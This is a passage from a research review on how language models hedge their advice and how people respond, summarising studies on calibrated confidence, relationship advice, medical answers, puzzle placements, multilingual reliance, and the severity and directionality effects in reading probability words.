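When an answer's scores were more faithful than average, training multiplied that part of the reward signal by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is higher the more accurately the model predicted how well it had expressed its confidence. A prediction of 0.9 for an answer that scored 0.4 gives a factor of 1.75, and a perfect prediction gives 2. The idea is that a model will learn to express its confidence better if it can judge how well it has done so.

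They trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets. The table shows average faithfulness.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

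GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with MetaFaith instructions. The exact size of Llama's gain is uncertain because its scores before training are identical to those in the *MetaFaith* paper on all ten datasets, and that paper used an older version of the measure. But on trivia, at least, the trained models' stated confidence rose with their own confidence, which could not happen if they hedged every answer equally.

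This is the strongest evidence so far that training can make hedges faithful across subjects. But none of the ten datasets consists of requests for advice, and the method only adjusts how firmly a model states each sentence. If it changed "have the gearbox repaired" to "you should probably have the gearbox repaired", the hedge would reflect how often the model gives the same recommendation, but the woman wouldn't know whether the doubt is about the fault or the price.

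### Hedging that does not vary with the case

Models can word advice badly in two ways, which call for different remedies. A model can hedge about equally in every case, so that its hedges carry no information. It can also hedge on the facts and then give firm advice that makes sense only if one version of the facts is true.

Models can hedge uniformly even when they have all the information they need. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, presented as another program's output. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, based on how closely the estimates agreed.

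GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing stronger likelihood phrases for higher probabilities, and its choices were close to what experts mean by those phrases. It scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the estimates. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

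The certainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A model's score drops if it leaves any of the seven phrases unused, but even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so "completely uncertain" was never a good description. When the researchers scored certainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Certainty still matters for advice, because a 50% estimate based on good data and a 50% guess call for different next steps. The study didn't test whether models suggest suitable actions, and it found no consistent effect of the stakes on how well they chose their words.

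*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), the largest comparison of advice, covers 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. It compares the top-voted reply to each post with replies from four models chosen for their low cost. Van Nuenen counted words that favor leaving, such as "leave" and "divorce", and words that favor staying, such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". A reply's "leave ratio" is the first group's share of the total. On 153 posts, mostly about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, at least 70% of the human comments used language in favor of leaving.

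| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted reply | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The gap widened as the community became more certain, from 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments favored leaving to 0.34 where 80% or more did. (These appear to be gaps between the community and the model closest to it, since the average gap on the 153 posts is 0.41.) Van Nuenen argues that if the models' caution came from real uncertainty, the gap should have shrunk in the clearest cases. On this view, there is a limit to how directive the models can be, whatever the situation.

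The table only partly supports this. The models' average leave ratio rose by about half on the high-consensus posts, from 0.30 to 0.46, and the ratio for top-voted replies also rose by half. The models' advice therefore varied with the case, but their ratio stayed at about half the human one. Choosing posts by how strongly human comments favored leaving also tends to raise the human ratio more than the models' ratio, which would widen the gap even if the models had no ceiling.

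A different comparison avoids that problem by using posts on which the models agreed about harm. All four classified 891 posts as involving some kind of harm. Their leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, only somewhat higher than the 0.28 on posts where none of them found harm, and well below the community's 0.64 on the same 891 posts. In one case, a husband monitored his wife's phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top reply told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and couples counseling.

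That reply is worded less firmly than the human one, but it also gives different advice, and the leave ratio can't distinguish between these two differences. Other word counts measure firmness more directly. Of the words that strengthen or weaken a claim, such as "definitely" and "perhaps", 42% were strengthening in the human replies, compared with 15% to 28% in the models' replies. The counts are crude. For example, "communicate" counts toward staying even in advice on how to tell a partner that it's over. But when two people compared 50 pairs of replies, they agreed on which one favored leaving more in all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference.

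The Reddit community's judgments serve here as a baseline for comparison, not as correct answers. Its voting system rewards bluntness, and its members hear one side of the story and don't find out whether the person can afford to leave. Its consensus may also reflect how familiar a story is as much as how serious the problem is, since controlling behavior accounts for 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts. A model that recommends leaving less often than Reddit does may be giving better advice, but it's harder to defend a model whose advice barely changes once it has recognized harm.

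Some of this caution is a default that a prompt can change. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply like a commenter on the forum, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%. DeepSeek started telling people to leave their partners, but GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they give a verdict. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions without a correct answer. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. The other four did so in at most a quarter of theirs, and Grok 4.6 gave a verdict in nearly every reply. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked, so the differences probably come from training rather than ability.

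The same noncommittal wording can accurately reflect one model's positions and misrepresent another's. When Pradhan and colleagues forced the models to choose a side on the policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on only 4%. Sonnet's noncommittal replies roughly match its lack of strong positions, but Muse's suggest a neutrality that its choices contradict. There may be good reasons to keep a chatbot's political leanings out of its advice, but a user can't tell from the wording whether the model rates the arguments as evenly balanced.

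### A hedge followed by firm advice

Models sometimes hedge in the right place but then give advice that disregards the hedge. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short descriptions of ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who has been cold in two meetings for no obvious reason, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Of the 72 responses, 63 recommended an action that presupposed one reading of the situation. Also 63, though not all the same ones, used words such as "maybe" and "it seems" but were still built around a single conclusion.

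In one example, a user asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini tentatively favored one explanation and then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". Yuan and colleagues fault this response because its advice treats the problem as an awkwardness the two friends can fix.

A rule against firm advice after a hedge seems too strict, because such advice is a problem only if it depends on the doubtful fact. Suppose a friend hasn't repaid a debt, and the chatbot thinks there is a 70% chance that he is avoiding it and a 30% chance that he forgot. If ending the friendship gains 2 when he is avoiding the debt and loses 10 when he forgot, it is worthwhile only when the chance of avoidance is above 10/12, or about 83%. At 70%, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so "He's probably avoiding you, so cut him off" would be bad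 advice even if the "probably" were perfectly calibrated. "He's probably avoiding you, so ask him about it" would be fine, because a gentle conversation is sensible in either case and is an easy way to find out which is true.

The study therefore probably overstates how often models make this mistake. Its counts are also rough. One researcher coded the responses, and no one checked whether a second person would have agreed. Yuan and colleagues report that nine responses preserved the ambiguity, but their figures for each model allow at most three. The study does show that a hedge in a response is weak evidence that the recommendation takes the uncertainty into account. Claude gave advice that presupposed one reading in 16 of 24 responses, the lowest rate of any model tested, but it hedged around a single conclusion in 22 of 24, the highest rate.

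A model that hedges everything equally needs to hedge less in clear cases, such as the husband who times his wife's shopping. A model that bases firm advice on a doubtful fact can fix this by adding a condition to the advice, as in "Ask him about the money, and if he changes the subject again, don't lend him any more." Another "maybe" in front of the fact would leave the advice just as firm.

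## What readers do with hedged advice

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with a faulty car "You should probably have the gearbox repaired" instead of "You should have the gearbox repaired". The word "probably" could lower her trust in the chatbot, make her less likely to book the repair, or make her better at judging when to follow the chatbot's advice. Researchers have measured all three effects, and one often changes without the others.

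Suppose a chatbot advises 100 car owners to repair their gearboxes, and this is the right advice for 70 of them. The table shows how many would decide well, by following right advice or ignoring wrong advice.

| Wording | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 90% | 90% | 66 |
| A hedge that lowers both rates | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| A hedge that lowers only the second | 90% | 60% | 75 |

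An experiment that measured only acceptance would find that both hedges made people more careful, but the first one leaves the owners worse off.

Counting decisions ignores their consequences, and a pointless repair may be much worse than a missed good one. The first hedge prevents 21 good repairs and 9 bad ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad repair loses more than 21/9, or about 2.3, times what a good one gains. But at that ratio, a repair is worth recommending only if the advice has at least a 70% chance of being right, which is exactly the chance it has. If a bad repair loses more than that, the chatbot shouldn't have recommended the repair at all. Whatever the numbers, a hedge that lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice in equal proportion helps only when following the advice would lose more than it gains on average. To find out whether a hedge gives people useful information, researchers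 have to record acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, studied how people respond to hedging in factual answers. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

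In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
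|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions that the AI got wrong, and people accepted its right answers about as often as before. So the hedges did help, although the people who never saw the AI's answers still did slightly better than anyone else. (The "no AI" figure for agreement is how often these people happened to reach the same answer.)

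The most likely reason that randomly placed hedges could help participants separate right answers from wrong ones is that participants could check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% said they had used their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. Looking up the answer helps even if the hedge that prompted the search was arbitrary.

First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, participants in this group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a difficult question. Readers may therefore take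 "I'm not sure" as a reason to doubt the AI's other answers too, but take "it's not clear" as a doubt about that question alone. This reading is tentative because the breakdown into right and wrong answers was exploratory.

Random hedges would be less useful with a more accurate AI. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, and would lower it by about nine points if the AI were right 90% of the time. These are rough estimates, because people would probably treat a more reliable system differently, but they suggest that the benefit in this experiment depended on the AI being wrong half the time.

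Participants in all three AI groups rated the system about equally competent and honest. Their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, but not with impersonal ones (3.36). First-person hedges had helped participants most, so a company that chose its hedges by customer satisfaction would have picked the less helpful wording.

### What people think a model knows

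Hedges should be more useful when they follow the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o gave for their answers to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also measured each model's token confidence, which participants never saw.

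The study used two measures to compare people with models. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no better.

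In a second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty in the opening words. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's token confidence, with unsure wording for low confidence. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is good evidence that well-placed hedges carry information. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants had to get that information from their own searches.

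If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" and then gives a four-paragraph explanation, the length of the explanation may weaken the hedge's effect, even if the explanation adds no evidence.

Two features of the design probably make hedges look more useful than they would be in ordinary use. First, the researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. On an ordinary mix of questions, a model has high confidence most of the time, so its hedges do less to distinguish one answer from another. Second, the study used token confidence, which a developer can read but a model's wording often fails to reflect. The main results are also about what people believed, and someone can believe that an answer is 60% likely to be right and still act on it.

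### The same hedge in another language

A hedge that works in English may not work in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed difficult geography questions to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 speakers for each language pair. Participants saw questions in both of their languages. With each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later.

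When the opening expressed strong certainty, people chose to rely on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In Japanese, the same people also relied more on weakly worded openings than they did in English. Japanese speakers use hedges routinely, so a Japanese "I think" may convey less doubt than its English translation. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English when prompted to express its certainty, but this may not keep Japanese users from relying on it too much, because they also discount the hedges.

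Rathi and colleagues estimate the overall risk by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Participants also never saw a complete answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Still, a developer who tests hedges on English speakers can't assume that translated hedges will have the same effect.

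Leaving out the hedge also affects how much readers rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues point out that people tend to rely on a plain answer ("The answer is...") even more than on one that stresses how certain the model is.

### Hedges on an AI's actions

In the experiments so far, people had to decide whether a statement was true. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to decide whether to let an AI's action stand, which is closer to what someone does with a recommendation.

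The action was placing a piece in a puzzle. A person who could see the target pattern, but not the available pieces, described a piece to an AI, for example by its color and markings. The AI, which couldn't see the pattern, chose from 24 similar-looking pieces, placed one and reported back. The person couldn't see the board, so the report was the only evidence of whether the AI had understood. Some reports just repeated the person's vague description, so the AI seemed to have understood even when it had placed the wrong piece.

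Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 adults in the United Kingdom recordings of people playing this game with GPT-4.1. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be correct and rated how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept the placement, have the AI undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. In the puzzles used for this study, the AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

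The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 42. The recorded placements were the same for everyone, but the groups saw different information about them:

- The first group saw the AI's original messages.
- For the second, the researchers added a precise description of the piece that the AI had placed.
- The third saw the descriptions and also a hedge on about half of the wrong placements. No right placement had a hedge. The researchers could do this because they knew which piece was correct, which a real system would not.
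- The fourth saw the descriptions and a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a fixed level. The researchers measured this by asking the model, separately, for the probability of each piece.
- The fifth saw the original messages and the board itself.

The next table covers all placements, whether or not they had a hedge.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference (points) |
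|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Descriptions | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Descriptions, hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Descriptions, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from the right ones. Describing what the AI had placed, without any hedge, cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points, which was much of the improvement. Someone who asked for diagonal lines and reads that the AI has placed a spiral can see the mistake at once.

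Hedges placed only on errors cut it by another 21 points, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). They had little effect on correct placements. People in this group made decisions about as good as those of people who could see the board. This is the best case for hedging an action, and it shows how hedges could help if a system were able to detect its own errors.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not reliably help. Compared with descriptions alone, acceptance fell by 7 points for wrong placements and by 18 for right ones. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that these hedges did harm, but they were clearly worse than the hedges placed only on errors.

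The reason is easier to see in the placements that had a hedge. For these placements, the researchers compared how often people accepted them when they saw the hedge with how often people accepted them when they saw only descriptions.

| Placements with a hedge | Accepted with description only | Accepted with description and hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged because they were wrong | 59% | 34% |
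| Wrong, hedged because the model was uncertain | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged because the model was uncertain | 87% | 49% |

People took the hedges seriously wherever they appeared. The drop from 59% to 34% was significant, but the drop from 57% to 41% was not. The largest drop was on right placements, though only 13 of these had a hedge and the researchers did not test that drop separately.

The problem was therefore the model's uncertainty estimates rather than how readers responded to them. Of the 42 placements with such a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so random hedging would have done nearly as well. The model's stated confidence separated right from wrong placements in this study no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), though it had done better over the full set of recordings (0.65). The fourth group therefore saw almost random hedges, and a model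 that could better tell its right placements from its wrong ones might get a better result.

However, random hedges had helped people with medical questions. Poelitz and colleagues describe that experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, but it did find one. The difference may be that the people with medical questions could look up the answer. In the puzzle study, a participant who doubted a placement could choose to ask for an explanation but would not get one, because the conversation was a recording. A poorly calibrated hedge may help someone who has a good way to check the answer and only discourage someone who doesn't. The woman with the car could take it to a mechanic, so even a poorly calibrated "probably" might help her.

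The results don't consistently show that rare hedges make messages without a hedge seem safer. When hedges were based on the model's uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong placements that had no hedge, compared with 56% with descriptions alone. But when hedges appeared only on errors, acceptance of the errors without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%.

The AI's low accuracy also affects these results, because someone who rejected every placement would have been right about 64% of the time. By the measure used in the car owners example, people made good decisions roughly 42% of the time with the original messages, 56% with descriptions, 54% with hedges from the model's uncertainty and 67% with hedges only on errors. Only the last of these hidden-board groups did better than rejecting every placement. If the AI were more reliable, mistaken hedges on correct placements would matter much more.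 The study also measured what people said they would do in someone else's game, where a mistake had no consequences for them.

### Badly calibrated confidence scores

Numbers can mislead people in the same way words can. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with recommendations from an AI that gave confidence scores. Each participant saw both well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores. The well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%, and the badly calibrated ones by only 2%.

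The miscalibrated confidence scores tended to make people accept wrong recommendations when the scores were high and reject correct ones when the scores were low. An AI that is always overconfident would mainly cause the first kind of mistake, and one that hedges too much would mainly cause the second.

Participants considered the AI more useful when its scores were well calibrated, but also when its scores were high. A developer who relies on user ratings therefore has some reason both to calibrate a model and to make it sound confident. These goals conflict whenever the model can't answer reliably.

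### Whether hedging costs trust

Evidence from other kinds of communication gives little reason to fear that people will stop trusting a system that admits doubt, though this fear might also lead developers to avoid hedges. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was not distinguishable from zero in 23 of the studies, and the result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws.

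Trust in the source is different from trust in the message. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combines four experiments in which people read a figure with or without a statement of its uncertainty. The statement lowered trust in the figure by about a third of a standard deviation. It also made the figure seem more uncertain, and this effect was about twice as strong for a verbal statement as for a numerical range. This is what a hedge should do if the figure is uncertain. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers but not their general opinion of the system.

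Uncertainty can also have opposite effects on different people that average out to zero. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the effect on trust depends on what a person already believes. They expected uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supports the reader's existing view. A user who already wants to repair her car might then resent a "probably" that a more skeptical user would appreciate.

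The 28 studies made different comparisons, a problem that also affects research on chatbots. Some compared an uncertain message with one that claimed certainty ("definitely repair it"), and others with one that didn't mention uncertainty ("repair it"). Most of the studies also used fictional communicators, so they can't show how hedging affects the reputation of a source that people use every day. Even firm evidence that hedges leave trust intact would not show that they improve decisions.

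### Personal advice over several weeks

The largest study of what people do with a chatbot's advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It used a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the advice.

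Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. Everyone received this warning, so the trial can't show whether it changed how many people followed the advice. The trial also did not vary how GPT-4o hedged. The closest it came was a prompt that told the model to put more emphasis on safety, which slightly reduced the number of suggestions it made but had no clear effect on how many people followed them.

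All the figures are self-reported. Some participants may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. In the control group, where the AI's advice was about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed it, so "following advice" can evidently mean something quite undemanding.

People were not clearly more selective about following advice when the stakes were higher. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60% of the people with high-stakes advice said they had followed it. The estimated share who followed advice fell slightly as the stakes rose, but the data were also consistent with no trend. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them did.

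Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. This may be true, but their result doesn't show that users were unreasonable. If one decision has ten times as much to gain and ten times as much to lose as another, advice needs the same probability of being right to be worth following in both. A person who follows advice about a career move as readily as advice about a hobby could therefore be making a sensible choice each time. People should be more cautious when the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain, but a rating of how "consequential" the advice is doesn't separate possible losses from possible gains.

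The participants also chose their own topics and mostly raised fairly low-stakes problems, and a filter replaced potentially harmful messages. The people who followed high-stakes advice may therefore have received good advice. The trial doesn't show whether they did, because nobody determined which advice was right for each person. After two to three weeks, though, the people who had discussed their problems reported no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

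### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who are unsure about an answer can accept it, reject it or decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, in which people mostly stopped declining to decide when an AI offered them an answer.

The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

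When no money was at stake, people with access to the AI also answered fewer questions correctly, 9.2% compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some of them must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the AI were more confident, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6.

Some participants could win ten cents for each right answer and lose ten cents for each wrong one. The researchers assigned these stakes at random, unlike in the trial of personal advice, so any difference between the groups is an effect of the stakes. When every question included a reminder of the payment rule, people consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%). They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without the AI declined 41% of the time.

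This is a response to the stakes, but far too small a one. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the AI were right on about 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, which works out to an average loss of six cents per question. People without it lost about half a cent per question, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Showing the AI's answer automatically instead of on request made little difference.

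The results apply less to people who use a reliable AI, since it is usually sensible for them to give an answer instead of saying "I don't know." The researchers also did not vary the wording of the AI's advice, so it is unknown whether "I'm not sure, but I think it's red" would have made people more willing to decline. They counted tentative guesses, such as "green?", as answers, so some people counted as answering may have doubted the AI's answer and repeated it with a question mark.

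### Checking in ordinary conversations

If hedges prompt people to check, some of that checking should show up in ordinary conversations with chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for it in 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to contribute them to research. A language model labeled each user's message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

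When users engaged with a claim or recommendation that they could check, 28.7% of their replies checked or challenged it. If the answer expressed uncertainty, checking was 10% more common relative to accepting, and challenging was 4% more common, after adjustment for factors such as the topic and the length of the answer. In conversations about technical problems, checking was 8% more common after such answers, but challenging was 14% less common. Perhaps users with a technical problem ask more questions instead of arguing when a chatbot admits that it is unsure.

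These differences are small, and the hedges may not have caused them. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users might have checked anyway. On the other hand, the transcripts don't show the kind of checking that mattered most in the medical experiment. A user who reads "I'm not sure", searches the web and returns to the conversation without mentioning the search is counted as accepting the answer.

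Checking and challenging were both more strongly associated with answers that suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation. Relative to accepting, checking was 23% more common after these answers, and challenging was 24% more common. This fits the idea that people are more likely to check when an answer includes a suggestion to do so than when it only sounds unsure, though here too the kind of question could explain the difference. Biswas and Lin did not grade the chatbots' answers, so we can't tell from their data whether users checked wrong answers more often than right ones.

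## How wording should change with the stakes

Suppose a chatbot tells a man there is an 8% chance that his mole, which has changed shape, is skin cancer, and tells a woman there is an 8% chance that a café is closed on Mondays. The man should see a doctor, but the woman should just walk to the café.

The threshold formula explains the difference. Suppose the man loses 1 point by seeing a doctor unnecessarily and gains 500 if the visit catches a cancer early. A visit is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the woman phones the café before going, she loses 1 point if the call was unnecessary and gains 4 if it saves her a walk, so she should call only if the chance that it's closed is above 20%. When both chances are 8%, the visit gains him about 39 points on average, and the call loses her 0.6.

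So the stakes should clearly change the advice, but it is less clear whether they should also change the words for how likely something is. If the chatbot calls both outcomes "very unlikely", its wording is consistent, but the man may stay at home. If it calls the cancer "quite possible" and the closed café "very unlikely", he will probably go, but the words no longer stand for a probability that anyone can check.

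### The severity effect

Readers already interpret probability words according to the stakes. Weber and Hilton showed in 1990 that people take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. Probability words leave plenty of room for such adjustments. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reports that people take "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%.

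Weber and Hilton compared a "slight chance" of skin cancer with a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances. Most people gave the phrase a higher probability for gastric disturbances, because people consider how common a condition is as well as how severe it is, and stomach trouble is much more common. (In another study, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than for rain in Cairo.) People who thought they were equally prone to both conditions gave "slight chance" a higher probability for skin cancer, the more severe one.

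Harris and Corner (2011), in *Evaluating environmental risks*, avoided this problem by keeping the event the same. Participants read that a rise in sea level around an island was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make the island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected it. Participants interpreted the phrase as a higher probability when the island would disappear, although cliffs don't affect how likely the sea is to rise.

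Weber's explanation is that the two possible errors have different costs. Someone who underestimates a slight chance of skin cancer may skip the checks that would have saved his life, while someone who overestimates it has some unnecessary checks and is then relieved. Suppose a reader has to settle on a single number *a* for a vague phrase. If each percentage point of underestimation costs *c<sub>u</sub>* and each point of overestimation costs *c<sub>o</sub>*, the number with the lowest expected cost satisfies

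$$P(\text{true chance} \le a) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

If "slight chance" could equally well mean anything from 1% to 10%, a reader for whom overestimating and underestimating are equally bad should settle on 5.5%. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, the reader should settle on 9.1%.

Weber finds the same pattern in estimates of prices. In a study by Birnbaum and Stegner, people judged the true value of a used car on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. The buyers' agents gave more weight to low estimates and the sellers' agents to high ones. In Weber's worked example, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. From these figures, a buyer puts the car's value at $2,025 and a seller puts it at $2,275.

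The effect doesn't depend on vague words. In Harris, Corner and Hahn's *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), participants saw a clear, objective display of the probability but still judged a controllable event as more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. Harris and colleagues also attribute this to the harm an error could cause, and argue that people have no built-in tendency to see bad events as more likely.

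Tact may also affect how people interpret probabilities expressed in words. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes research on doctors who say that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognize the understatement and correct for it, which also raises the probability they assign to bad news. Tact can't explain the 2009 result, where nobody was softening anything. But if the man with the mole expects a chatbot to soften bad news, and its "possibly" is literal, he will worry too much.

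### Hedges that point toward or away from action

Two phrases can stand for about the same probability and still lead to different decisions. "There's some chance that it will help" draws attention to possible success, while "it's doubtful that it will help" draws attention to failure. Teigen calls this property directionality. Asking people to complete a sentence can reveal it. They explain why a tennis player "has a chance" of winning by mentioning her strengths, and why it is "uncertain" that she will win by mentioning her opponent's.

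Teigen and Brun (1999) tested how the wording of a probability affects advice. Participants read about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. When they read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did. People take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. In another group, which saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

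Whether a treatment with a 30% chance of success is worth trying depends on its side effects, its price and how bad the migraines are. None of these differed between the groups, so people were treating the hedge on the fact as advice. Similarly, the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested often changed their recommendation when the same odds appeared as a chance of failure.

Readers are reasonable to do this, because human speakers choose these phrases for a reason. Teigen reports that people tend to call an outcome "probable" when their estimate has risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" when it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Listeners can therefore infer something about the direction of the evidence from the phrase. A chatbot's choice of phrase may not carry that information.

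Directionality can also distort what people conclude from several sources. If two financial analysts both say that a stock is "rather likely" to be profitable, people infer that a profit is "quite likely". If both say that a rise is "not completely certain", people put the combined chance lower than either analyst did. Someone who consults two chatbots could therefore become more or less confident depending only on which phrase both chatbots use.

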